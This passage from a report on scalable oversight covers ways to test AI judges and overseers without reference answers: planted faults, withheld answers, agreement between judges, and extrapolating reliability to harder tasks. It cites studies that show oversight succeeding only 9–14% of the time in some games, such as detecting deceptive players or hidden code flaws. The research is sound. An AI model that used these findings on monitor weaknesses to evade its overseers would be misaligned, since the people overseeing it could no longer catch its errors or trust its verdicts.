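René Just and colleagues tested this assumption for software in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They compared 357 real faults in open-source programs with artificial faults made by small changes to the code. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also exposed artificial faults that other tests had missed. So artificial faults are a useful guide to how good a set of tests is, but more than a quarter of the real faults had no counterpart among them.

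The assumption looks weaker for AI-written work. People can plant only errors they can think of, and the errors that matter most in difficult work may be ones nobody knows how to make on purpose. *Hard2Verify* also showed that some models' natural errors are much harder for checkers to catch than others', so a planted error would have to match the model as well as the subject.

### Withholding references on tasks that have them

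A developer can also test an overseer on tasks that have reference answers, hide the answers from the overseer, and use them afterwards to grade its verdicts. Khan and colleagues measured debate this way, and Xu and colleagues did the same with their partial checks. To apply the result to tasks without reference answers, the developer has to assume that the overseer is equally reliable on both.

Beyond Lean's own checks, the translation study by Zhang and colleagues tested how an AI judge performs on newer models' work. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, or 81%, that a pair of AI judges made on the GPT-5.2 agent's work. One of those judges, GPT-5.2, then graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A review classified only 4 of its 54 rejections, or 7%, as real translation errors.

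Most of the translations the judge rejected were now correct, mainly because the newer models made far fewer mistakes. The judge had not necessarily become less accurate. If nearly all the accepted translations were faithful, the judges in the first case wrongly rejected about 9% of the faithful translations, and GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 12% in the second. A developer who assumed that four in five rejections were still justified would have greatly overestimated how many mistakes the new models made.

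The comparison has two weaknesses. The first figure comes from a pair of judges and the second from only one of them. Other AI models also did the second review, and Claude Opus 5.5 was both a reviewer and one of the models whose translations were reviewed. Lean proofs that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent gave some independent support.

Verdicts can also be too lenient. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey missed most of a stronger model's wrong answers, but it would have looked much safer if tested only on the weaker model's answers.

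Developers can instead compare AI judges with each other, which requires no reference answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this with five AI judges of a coaching program for dental hygiene students. The method exposed some practical faults, including answers that had been cut short and a judge that flagged invented facts when no other judge did. But it could not show whether that judge was wrong or the only one to notice. DeShong and colleagues treat agreement as a way to choose which judges an expert should review, and no expert had yet graded the answers.

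### Tracking results as the work gets harder

A developer can measure an overseer's reliability at several levels of difficulty and extend the trend to harder tasks, rather than assume that reliability stays the same. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the hardest level anyone can grade.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They rated both on a scale like the one for chess players in four games: debate, finding a deceptive player, detecting hidden flaws in code, and a war game. With the overseen model 400 points ahead, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other games. They expected success to fall further as the models became stronger.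 Because results differed so much between games, a trend measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

Even on a single task, a few measurements can fit very different predictions. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of errors at the first level of difficulty, 90% at the second and 82% at the third. If the rate keeps falling by an average of 6.5 points per level, it will be about 63% at the sixth level. If instead the odds of catching an error keep shrinking by the same factor, it will be about 35%. Both curves fit the three points fairly well, and choosing between them requires graded results from a harder level.
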